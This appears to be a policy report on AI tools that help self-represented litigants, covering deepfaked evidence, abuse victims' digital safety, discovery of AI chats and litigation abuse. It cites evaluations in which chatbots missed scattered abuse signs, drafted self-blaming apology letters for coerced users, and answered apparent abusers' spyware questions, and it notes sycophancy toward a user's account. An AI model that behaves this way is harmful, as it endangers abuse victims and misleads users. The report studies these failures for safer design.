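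Heaton and colleagues warn that detectors can be highly accurate on clean test files but fail on real-world fakes, sometimes because someone has applied a simple filter. A litigant's copy is rarely clean, since the other side may have taken a screenshot, sent it through a messaging app, then printed and scanned it for the court. Accuracy figures for such exhibits are hard to find, so a provider would have to test a detector on printed and scanned screenshots before relying on it.

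Trying several detectors can make false alarms more likely. If three programs each wrongly flag 10% of real pictures, and their mistakes are independent, at least one will flag a given real picture about 27% of the time. A user who wants the picture to be fake may bring only the positive result to court.

Detectors also look for signs of AI, so they can miss messages faked without it. If someone renames a contact and texts themselves from a second phone, the screenshot contains nothing made by AI. Detectors may also flag a real photo that a phone has automatically sharpened. The user couldn't easily explain a detector's score to a judge. Joseph Pochron, a digital investigator, told a 2025 symposium that each tool on the market is a black box in how it reaches its percentage, according to Axios' *Courts aren't ready for AI-generated evidence* (2025).

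A person accused of sending a message already knows whether they sent it, so they shouldn't abandon a true denial because a detection tool rates the message "probably real". A rating of "probably fake" won't do much to persuade the judge. The phone, the full conversation and the messaging company's log would be more useful.

### When someone calls real evidence a deepfake

Suppose a father left a threatening voicemail for his former partner, and she has played it for the court. He asks a tool to write that it's a deepfake. The tool can't tell whether he left it, so it should ask him. If he says he did, it should refuse to write the denial and explain that a false denial could be perjury. It can still help him explain the context of the call truthfully. Because a threat can be a crime, the tool should also suggest that he speak to a criminal defence lawyer before explaining anything in writing.

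If a user says he never left the voicemail that his former partner has offered as evidence, the tool can help him deny it and ask for the full recording. If he doesn't remember, his declaration should say that. The tool may help someone who is lying, but he is the one swearing to the denial, and his former partner can question him about it.

The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this danger the "liar's dividend": as more people learn about deepfakes, it becomes easier to deny real recordings. Courts have sometimes responded firmly. In *Huang v. Tesla*, the company refused to admit that a video of Elon Musk talking about its Autopilot system was genuine, arguing that his fame could make him a target for deepfakes. *Navigating Deepfakes in Litigation, Arbitration, and Mediation* (Ferraro, Avsec and colleagues, 2026) reports that the judge called this argument "deeply troubling".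 According to the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, the judge worried that every famous person could avoid responsibility for their own recorded words.

Other judges have let lawyers raise doubts with little evidence. At Kyle Rittenhouse's criminal trial in Wisconsin, the defence objected when prosecutors tried to zoom in on an iPad video, claiming that the zoom function used AI to change the picture. Mitchell explains that the judge required prosecutors to prove through an expert that it didn't. They had no expert ready, so they couldn't zoom in. If a judge in a protective-order case took the same approach, a petitioner without a lawyer might be unable to enlarge a photo of her injury.

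In *United States v. Whitehead*, a 2024 federal fraud case, the defence suggested that recorded phone calls might be deepfakes. The FBI agent who testified couldn't confirm that the recordings were unaltered when the FBI received them. According to Matthewman, the judge let the jury hear both the recordings and the challenge to them. The jury convicted, and the judge refused a new trial.

Matthewman told LaGrone that he worries about jurors who stop trusting any audio or video. Family and protective-order cases usually have no jury, but a judge can have the same doubts. The petitioner has to prove the abuse, so if a baseless claim that the evidence is fake leaves the judge undecided, the petitioner loses.

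A tool should therefore never suggest the deepfake argument just because an exhibit hurts the user's case. Providers can test this by uploading a genuine recording and asking, as the person heard on it, "How do I fight this?" The tool should ask whether the recording is accurate and complete before it mentions AI. If the other side claims that a user's genuine recording is fake, the tool can also remind the user to bring the original device and be ready to explain when they made the recording and what happened to it afterwards.

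### New rules, and who can use them

In 2025 Louisiana passed Act 250, which gives parties a procedure for questioning whether digital evidence is authentic. Practice Source explains that parties must disclose evidence they know someone has altered or made with AI, and that the act moves these disputes ahead of the trial. The act's duty to check evidence applies to lawyers, which could help tenants because most landlords have a lawyer. The duty helps less in a protective-order case where neither side has a lawyer, and someone who has faked evidence is unlikely to disclose it.

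Proposed federal Rule 707 would do little about deepfakes. It covers machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert, such as a program's analysis of stock trades, and would require it to meet the standard for expert testimony, which calls for enough facts and a reliable method, reliably applied. A forger doesn't present a fake text message as machine-generated. *Judicial Approaches to Acknowledged and Unacknowledged AI Generated Evidence* (Grossman and Grimm, 2025) distinguishes AI evidence that a party discloses from AI evidence that a party passes off as something else, and Rule 707 is aimed at the disclosed kind.

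The rule could even make it harder to challenge a fake. A detector's score is also machine output, so a litigant who offered one as evidence without an expert might have to prove that the detector was reliable.

A federal judicial panel voted 8–1 to seek public comment on the rule, according to Popular Science. The panel published it in August 2025 without endorsing it. The rule was still a proposal around May 2026, when Matthewman argued against it, saying it would encourage parties to offer AI evidence without a witness the other side could question.

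Proposed Rule 901(c) deals with fakes more directly. The idea, as Ferraro and colleagues describe it, is that the person challenging an exhibit must first give the court some reason to think it is fabricated, and the person offering it must then show that the exhibit is more likely than not authentic. The rules committee was still considering the proposal in spring 2026. Matthewman proposes something similar and expects the challenger will usually need "expert or direct testimony".

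The rule's usefulness to someone without a lawyer depends mainly on whether their own testimony would be enough for the first step. Few could use the rule if they needed an expert, but if a bare denial were enough, an abusive partner could make a petitioner prove the origin of every message. A fair compromise would require a sworn denial of specific messages plus one supporting reason, such as a missing phone number or a company log. Someone in Sims's position could probably do that without an expert.

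State family and housing courts wouldn't have to follow either federal rule, though many states model their evidence rules on the federal ones. Guidance for judges could help sooner. The National Center for State Courts has published two short guides called bench cards, one for AI evidence that a party discloses and one for suspected fakes (National Center for State Courts' *AI-generated evidence*). BGR's *AI Generated Evidence Is Finding Its Way Into Courtrooms* mentions a list of nine questions for working out whether AI made an exhibit. A court task force in California is also preparing guidance. None of this binds judges, but they can easily ask both sides such questions when neither has a lawyer.

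CBA National, a Canadian lawyers' magazine, warned in 2024 that courts would come to depend on experts, which would increase costs for all sides. Examining a phone can easily cost more than the month's rent in dispute. Heaton and colleagues also point out that courts could slow down severely if every disputed voicemail or screenshot needed a forensic investigation.

Even with a lawyer, Sims needed eight months to get the charge over the texts dropped. A person who faces similar screenshots at a protective-order hearing may have two or three weeks and no lawyer. A tool can help most by prompting them to request their phone records on the first day, because these may take longer to arrive than anything else they need.

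## How should a tool protect people when a case involves abuse?

A tool should check whether its user can chat safely before it asks what happened. A man who reads his partner's phone may learn from a single chat that she plans to leave. The other side may also obtain the chat through the court. The user may also be the abuser, which can be hard to detect from only one side's account.

Any tool that handles family or housing cases will have users who face abuse. *For Technologists*, from the US National Network to End Domestic Violence (NNEDV), says that intimate partner violence has affected two in five American women and one in four men. A safety check that runs only for people who click on "protective orders" would miss a tenant who asks how to end her lease early because her former partner has a key.

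### Is the device safe?

NNEDV's *Technology Safety Plan* recommends that people who suspect monitoring use a device the other person has never had access to and can't reach now, such as a library computer or a friend's phone. A shared account can be as risky as a shared phone because, as the Daily Herald explains, anyone with the password can log in on another device and read the chat history later.

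A tool should therefore show a short message before the user types anything:

> Could someone who frightens you see this device or account? If so, it may be safer to use a friend's phone or a library computer. From a phone they can't check, you can call the National Domestic Violence Hotline at 800-799-7233. If you are in danger now, call 911.

This message should be fixed text. The tool should also work without an account, have a neutral page title and send no emails or notifications unless the user asks for them. Organisations that chat with victims online can set the chat to erase itself when the conversation ends, according to NNEDV's *Chat with Survivors* (2019). Erasing the chat doesn't clear the browser's history or stop spyware that records the screen, so the tool shouldn't promise that a chat is secret.

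Saved drafts, such as unfinished petitions on Arizona's AZPOINT, need the same care. Saving a draft helps someone who can write only when her partner is out, but she needs a password he can't guess and an email account he can't open.

The tool shouldn't tell everyone to change their passwords or wipe their history, because an abusive partner who is suddenly locked out may become suspicious.

### Filing, serving and addresses

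The person accused of abuse usually learns about the case when an officer or process server delivers the papers, and may react violently. Before the user files, the tool should ask where she and the children will be when the papers are delivered and whether the other person has a key. It should offer to connect her with a domestic violence advocate, who can help her plan. It shouldn't tell her to put off filing, because waiting may be dangerous too.

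Court forms can also reveal where someone lives. A petition often lists the places the other person must stay away from, so a woman who has moved in secret may give him her new address by asking the judge to keep him away from it. The tool could write:

> Does he know where you live now? If not, it's safer to leave the address off this form until you've asked the clerk how to keep it confidential and whether he would still get a copy.

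A court may hide a victim's address from the public but still send it to the other side. Many states run programmes that give victims a substitute mailing address. The software should search the exhibits for the real address, since a phone bill, a letter from a child's new school or the location data in a photo can reveal it. If it finds the address, it should show the user everywhere it appears and explain how to ask the court about removing it.

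### How well do chatbots answer victims?

*Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and two chatbots built for victims of partner violence, Ruth and Aimee, on questions about spyware, hijacked accounts, trackers and similar abuse. The researchers collected the questions from research papers, Reddit and Quora, and checked the answers against advice from organisations that support victims.

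The researchers found that 86% of the 268 answers they rated were inaccurate, incomplete or unsafe. Ruth and Aimee did no better than the general models. They rated 54% of GPT-4o's answers and 74% of Aimee's as unsafe, often because a warning was missing. In 80 answers, the chatbot didn't mention that changing a device or account could make the abuser more violent. In 46, it didn't suggest keeping the phone or account as evidence, and losing that evidence could hurt someone's court case. Some advice was useless, such as using a VPN against spyware, because a VPN hides an internet address but does nothing about a program already on the phone.

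The researchers also asked 114 people who had experienced this kind of abuse to rate sample answers. Most felt at least somewhat confident about following the advice, and their ratings were not significantly higher for answers that experts considered perfect than for flawed ones. Only 22 answers were perfect, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests victims may not notice a dangerous omission. Many found the advice overwhelming (one of Ruth's replies was 692 words long) or feared retaliation. One person pointed out that getting her own phone plan would be hard while her spouse paid the bills, and could start an argument about why she wanted one.

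These models are now old, and each got only one message and couldn't ask a question. Newer models probably make fewer technical mistakes. But the prompts for GPT-4o described the user as a victim who wanted safe advice, and people asking about a lease or a custody form often won't say that.

### Signs spread over a long chat

*Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) tested what happens when people reveal their problems gradually. The test used a 21-message chat about everyday tasks, such as planning a trip and working out a budget. Five signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse appeared either together in the last message or one at a time over the course of the chat. Mental health support workers in London set the standard for how strongly the AI should respond. The table shows how often each model's last reply met that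 standard.

| Model | All five signs in one message | Signs spread over the chat |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% |

The figures combine all three problems, so they aren't success rates for domestic abuse alone. But the bottom four models also did significantly worse with scattered signs when only the abuse chats were counted. Some responses that missed the standard still addressed the user's situation. GPT-5.5 at least suggested getting support in 71% of the chats with scattered signs, but the support workers usually wanted a firmer response.

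Another Claude model graded the replies and might have favoured the two Claude models tested, although one of the researchers checked 80 of the grades and closely agreed with them. The researchers also turned off the models' reasoning and left out the extra instructions and filters that companies add to their products, so the chatbots people use may do better or worse.

A tenant might reveal abuse gradually. She asks for help with a letter to her landlord, mentions that her husband keeps her bank card, and ten minutes later says she has to finish before he checks her phone. A tool should regularly review the whole conversation for such signs, not just the latest message. It could then ask, "You mentioned that he keeps your bank card and checks your phone. Is it safe to keep chatting here?" Asking this is better than telling her she is a victim of abuse, because she may not accept that description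 and her husband may read the message.

### Should a tool write the apology?

Coercive control is a pattern of surveillance, isolation and rules that takes away a person's freedom, often without physical violence. In *Same violence, different answer*, Chang, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch (2026) wrote a message in which a woman whose boyfriend wants to track her location asks for a letter apologising for having refused, taking all the blame and promising to obey. They sent versions of it to seven models in nine languages and collected 3,528 replies.

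GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 never wrote the letter. The other five models declined to write it 70% of the time in English, 47% in Spanish and 20% in Chinese. DeepSeek V4 Flash declined 84% of the time in English but only 2% in Chinese. A provider that tests its tool only in English could therefore miss a serious failure.

Two-thirds of the letters the five models wrote came in replies that also described the boyfriend's behaviour as control, manipulation or something similar. The models declined more often when his excuse was that he wanted to protect her (67% of the time) than when he spoke only of love or said that a former girlfriend had cheated on him (45% in both cases).

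Chang and colleagues count declining as the protective choice, but they didn't consult any survivors of abuse. A woman may know that an apology is the safest way to get through tonight, and if the chatbot refuses, she can write one herself. But a letter accepting all the blame could be used later as evidence against her. A tool could explain that risk, ask whether she is afraid of what will happen if she doesn't send it, and offer an advocate's number. If she still wants to calm her abuser down, it could help with a short message that admits no fault.

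Someone who asks to drop a protective order may also be under pressure. The tool should explain how to ask the judge, what protection they would lose, and that an advocate can talk it through with them first. It should also ask whether anyone told them to drop the order. The choice is theirs, but the tool shouldn't write that they made up the abuse unless they say, without pressure, that they did. In that case they need a lawyer, because they may already have sworn that the abuse happened.

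### Chatbots built for victims

Some people will tell a chatbot things they wouldn't tell a person. Women interviewed for *Introducing a Chatbot to Support Victim-Survivors of Domestic Abuse* thought a chatbot would be anonymous and less judgmental. One in Finland said a counselling clinic and a church worker had both told people like her to "try to get along". Rumschlag of DomesticShelters.org told Nonprofit Quarterly that many victims never seek formal help, and that many think they aren't being abused if they haven't been hit yet. These people may stop using a tool that only refers them to a hotline.

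AinoAid is a chatbot for people affected by domestic violence. *From needs assessment to usability testing* reports that people interviewed for its development wanted help recognising abuse, assessing risk and staying safe, as well as legal information. One interviewee suggested explaining how long each step takes, because people often don't know what will happen next. A court-help tool is well placed to do this because the court knows how soon it usually holds a hearing and who delivers the papers.

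There is little evidence that such tools make anyone safer. *AI-Enabled First-Response Support After Sexual and Gender-Based Violence* (Bailo, Carsana and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 27 publications on AI tools for early support and found no tests of a tool as part of a working service. The research mostly covered technical accuracy and whether people liked the tools, and rarely examined whether users reached help or came to harm. Privacy is not guaranteed either. Chang and colleagues cite an audit that found 16 of 36 domestic violence chatbots had no privacy policy.

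Guided interviews such as AZPOINT avoid some of these problems because staff can check every path for safety in advance, including what happens if the user leaves halfway through. But if a form asks about violence, a user may tick "No" because nobody has hit her. The form should ask in everyday words about any threats, stalking or monitoring that the state's law covers.

Colorado's subcommittee prefers that tools for domestic violence cases run on the provider's own computers, so that no AI company receives the chats. But DeepSeek V4 and Llama 4 Maverick, which providers can download and run themselves, did much worse than the Claude models in the test with scattered signs. A provider could use a downloadable model and have fixed software handle the safety questions, but it would have to test the combination. Running the model privately also doesn't protect a user whose partner is reading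 her screen.

### Can the other side demand the chats?

A court may order someone to hand over their AI chats. The New York and Michigan rulings of February 2026 are the best guide so far, although neither came from a family or protective-order case.

In the New York case, prosecutors accused Bradley Heppner, an executive, of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After learning that he was a target of the investigation, he used Claude to write reports on his possible defences. FBI agents seized about 31 of these documents when they searched his home. In *United States v. Heppner*, Rakoff (2026) ruled that prosecutors could read them.

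Heppner had claimed two kinds of protection. One was attorney–client privilege, which covers confidential communication between a client and a lawyer for legal advice. Judge Rakoff held that it didn't apply because Claude isn't a lawyer and the chats weren't confidential, since Anthropic could train on them and disclose them to others. Giving the documents to his lawyers afterwards didn't make them privileged. Even if some of the information had come from his lawyers, he lost any privilege over it by typing it into Claude.

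The other protection, for work product, covers material prepared for a case. Rakoff held that its purpose is to protect lawyers' thinking, and Heppner hadn't used Claude at his lawyers' request. If he had, Claude might arguably have counted as their agent.

In the Michigan case, *Warner v. Gilbarco* (US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2026), Sohyon Warner was representing herself in an employment dispute. The companies she was suing demanded all documents about her use of AI in the lawsuit. Magistrate Judge Patti refused, mainly because they had asked 18 days after the deadline, but he added that the material would have been protected even if they had asked in time. The federal rule for civil cases protects what a party prepares as well as what a lawyer prepares. A party loses that protection by sharing the material with an opponent, or in a way likely to let an opponent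 get it. Patti didn't think Warner had done either by using ChatGPT.

Warner represented herself, which explains much of the difference. The Michigan ruling also wasn't based on attorney–client privilege, the claim that failed most clearly in *Heppner*. Still, the judges disagreed about what a chatbot is. Rakoff treated typing into Claude as telling an outsider, while Patti treated ChatGPT as a tool. McGuireWoods' *Courts Begin to Address AI’s Evidentiary Issues* (2026) calls Rakoff's decision on work product surprising. Colorado's subcommittee considers the question unsettled and wants the state's supreme court or legislature to decide it.

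Even the Michigan approach would leave gaps for a victim of abuse. Work product covers preparation for a case, so it may not cover a chat from months earlier in which a woman asked whether her husband's behaviour was normal. It also doesn't protect the underlying facts, so her husband's lawyer can still ask her about them under oath. Patti protected Warner's AI use but, in the same decision, ordered her to sign releases for records from two therapists and a doctor.

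### What to tell users before they type

Wong (2026), of Tech Safety Canada, warns that AI companies may keep chats without the user's knowledge and that an opponent may get them through legal discovery. Deleting a chat doesn't always prevent this. In June 2025, NNEDV's *New OpenAI Court Order Raises Serious Concerns About AI Privacy and Safety* (2025) warned that OpenAI had to preserve even deleted and temporary chats because of a lawsuit by the *New York Times*. That order applied to one lawsuit, but a court could issue a similar order in another.

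A tool could show this notice after the question about the device:

> This chat may not stay private. The company that runs it may keep a copy, and a court could order you or the company to hand it over. You can ask about forms and deadlines without giving names or addresses. If you have a lawyer, talk to them before you paste in anything they told you. If you may have broken the law or an order, speak to a lawyer before you describe it here.

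The provider has to make the notice match what it does with chats. A tool should also ask for as little information as possible. To explain how to respond to a protective order, it needs the county and the hearing date, not the whole history of the relationship. When the user is ready to write a declaration, the tool can suggest writing it with an advocate. Many states protect what victims tell advocates, though the rules vary.

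Safety can conflict with the duty to keep evidence. A woman may want to delete a chat so her partner won't find it, but once a court case is likely, deleting it could look like destroying evidence. The tool should tell her that her safety comes first, and suggest asking an advocate or lawyer how to save a copy somewhere safe before she deletes it from her phone.

None of this means victims shouldn't use AI. Wong argues that banning support workers from using it leads some to use it quietly without guidance, and the same could happen with victims.

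### When the user may be the abuser

Litigation abuse means using court cases to exhaust, frighten or find another person. Suppose a protective order forbids a father from contacting his children's mother. He can still file a motion every month. Each motion may cost her a day's pay and the price of childcare, and put her in the same room as him.

AI makes it much cheaper for a controlling former partner to file repeated motions. A lawyer would charge for each one and might eventually refuse to file more, while a chatbot can draft one in minutes. A former partner using a chatbot could file as many papers as Graciela Dela Torre did in her insurance dispute. Nobody seems to have measured how often former partners use AI this way.

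Chatbots may also help abusers outside court. Prakash and colleagues included some questions that seemed to come from abusers, such as which spyware works on a new iPhone. All four chatbots could help with such requests, and Ruth and Aimee answered two-thirds of them. That seems to be only four of six questions, so the exact rate is unreliable. But even when a chatbot is made for victims, its developers can't assume that every user is a victim.

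Some requests justify caution, although each can have an innocent explanation.

| What the user asks for | Possible innocent reason | What the tool should do |
|---|---|---|
| Another motion on something the judge has already decided | Something important has changed | Ask what is new, and don't draft the motion if nothing is |
| The other person's new address, workplace or routine | They need to deliver court papers | Explain how to serve papers through an officer or the court, and don't search for the person |
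| A message to someone an order protects | They need to arrange a visit with the children | Check what contact the order allows, and explain how to ask the judge to change it |
| Records from the other person's therapist or a shelter | The records may matter to custody | Explain that the law may protect them, and suggest a lawyer |
| Papers meant to "bankrupt her" or "make him pay for leaving" | They are angry and don't mean it literally | Refuse to draft for that purpose, and ask what they want the judge to decide |

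The tool can apply these rules without deciding who the abuser is. For example, it can refuse to help any father find his former wife's new flat to deliver court papers. Refusing protects her if he is dangerous, and a father who has never hurt anyone can still have an officer deliver the papers or ask the judge to allow another method.

A tool can also help someone targeted by repeated court filings. It can list every motion the other person has filed, with its date and result, and help her ask to attend hearings by video. Some judges can require a person to get permission before filing again. Washington State, for example, lets judges restrict cases brought mainly to harass, intimidate or keep contact with a former partner, if a court has already found that the person bringing them committed domestic violence.

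### Why guessing can harm a real victim

A tool that tried to identify the abuser would often have to rely on misleading signs. A woman whose former husband breaks a protective order five times may file five motions, but someone harassing a former partner might file just as many. She may have hit back, sound furious or describe events out of sequence, while he may be calm and well organised. Abusers also often claim to be the victim. Chang and colleagues cite experiments in which such claims made observers find the real victim less believable and more to blame.

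Sycophancy makes language models likely to accept the user's account, so a model could tell each parent that the other is the abuser. A model may also assume that the victim is a woman, which would fail many abused men and people in same-sex relationships.

If the tool wrongly decides that a victim is the abuser, it may refuse to help her hours before a hearing, and she may conclude that the judge won't believe her either. If it mistakes an abuser for a victim, it may help make the abuser's account more convincing. The tool should therefore refuse only particular requests, such as help with finding an address or breaking a court order, and keep explaining deadlines and hearings to everyone. People accused of abuse need that help too, because some are innocent and few have anyone else to ask.

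Both sides in a case may use the same tool. The provider must keep their chats and documents separate, and the tool should never reveal whether the other person has used it. If someone asks, "Has my wife started a protective-order case?", the tool should explain how the court notifies people about cases and say nothing about her.
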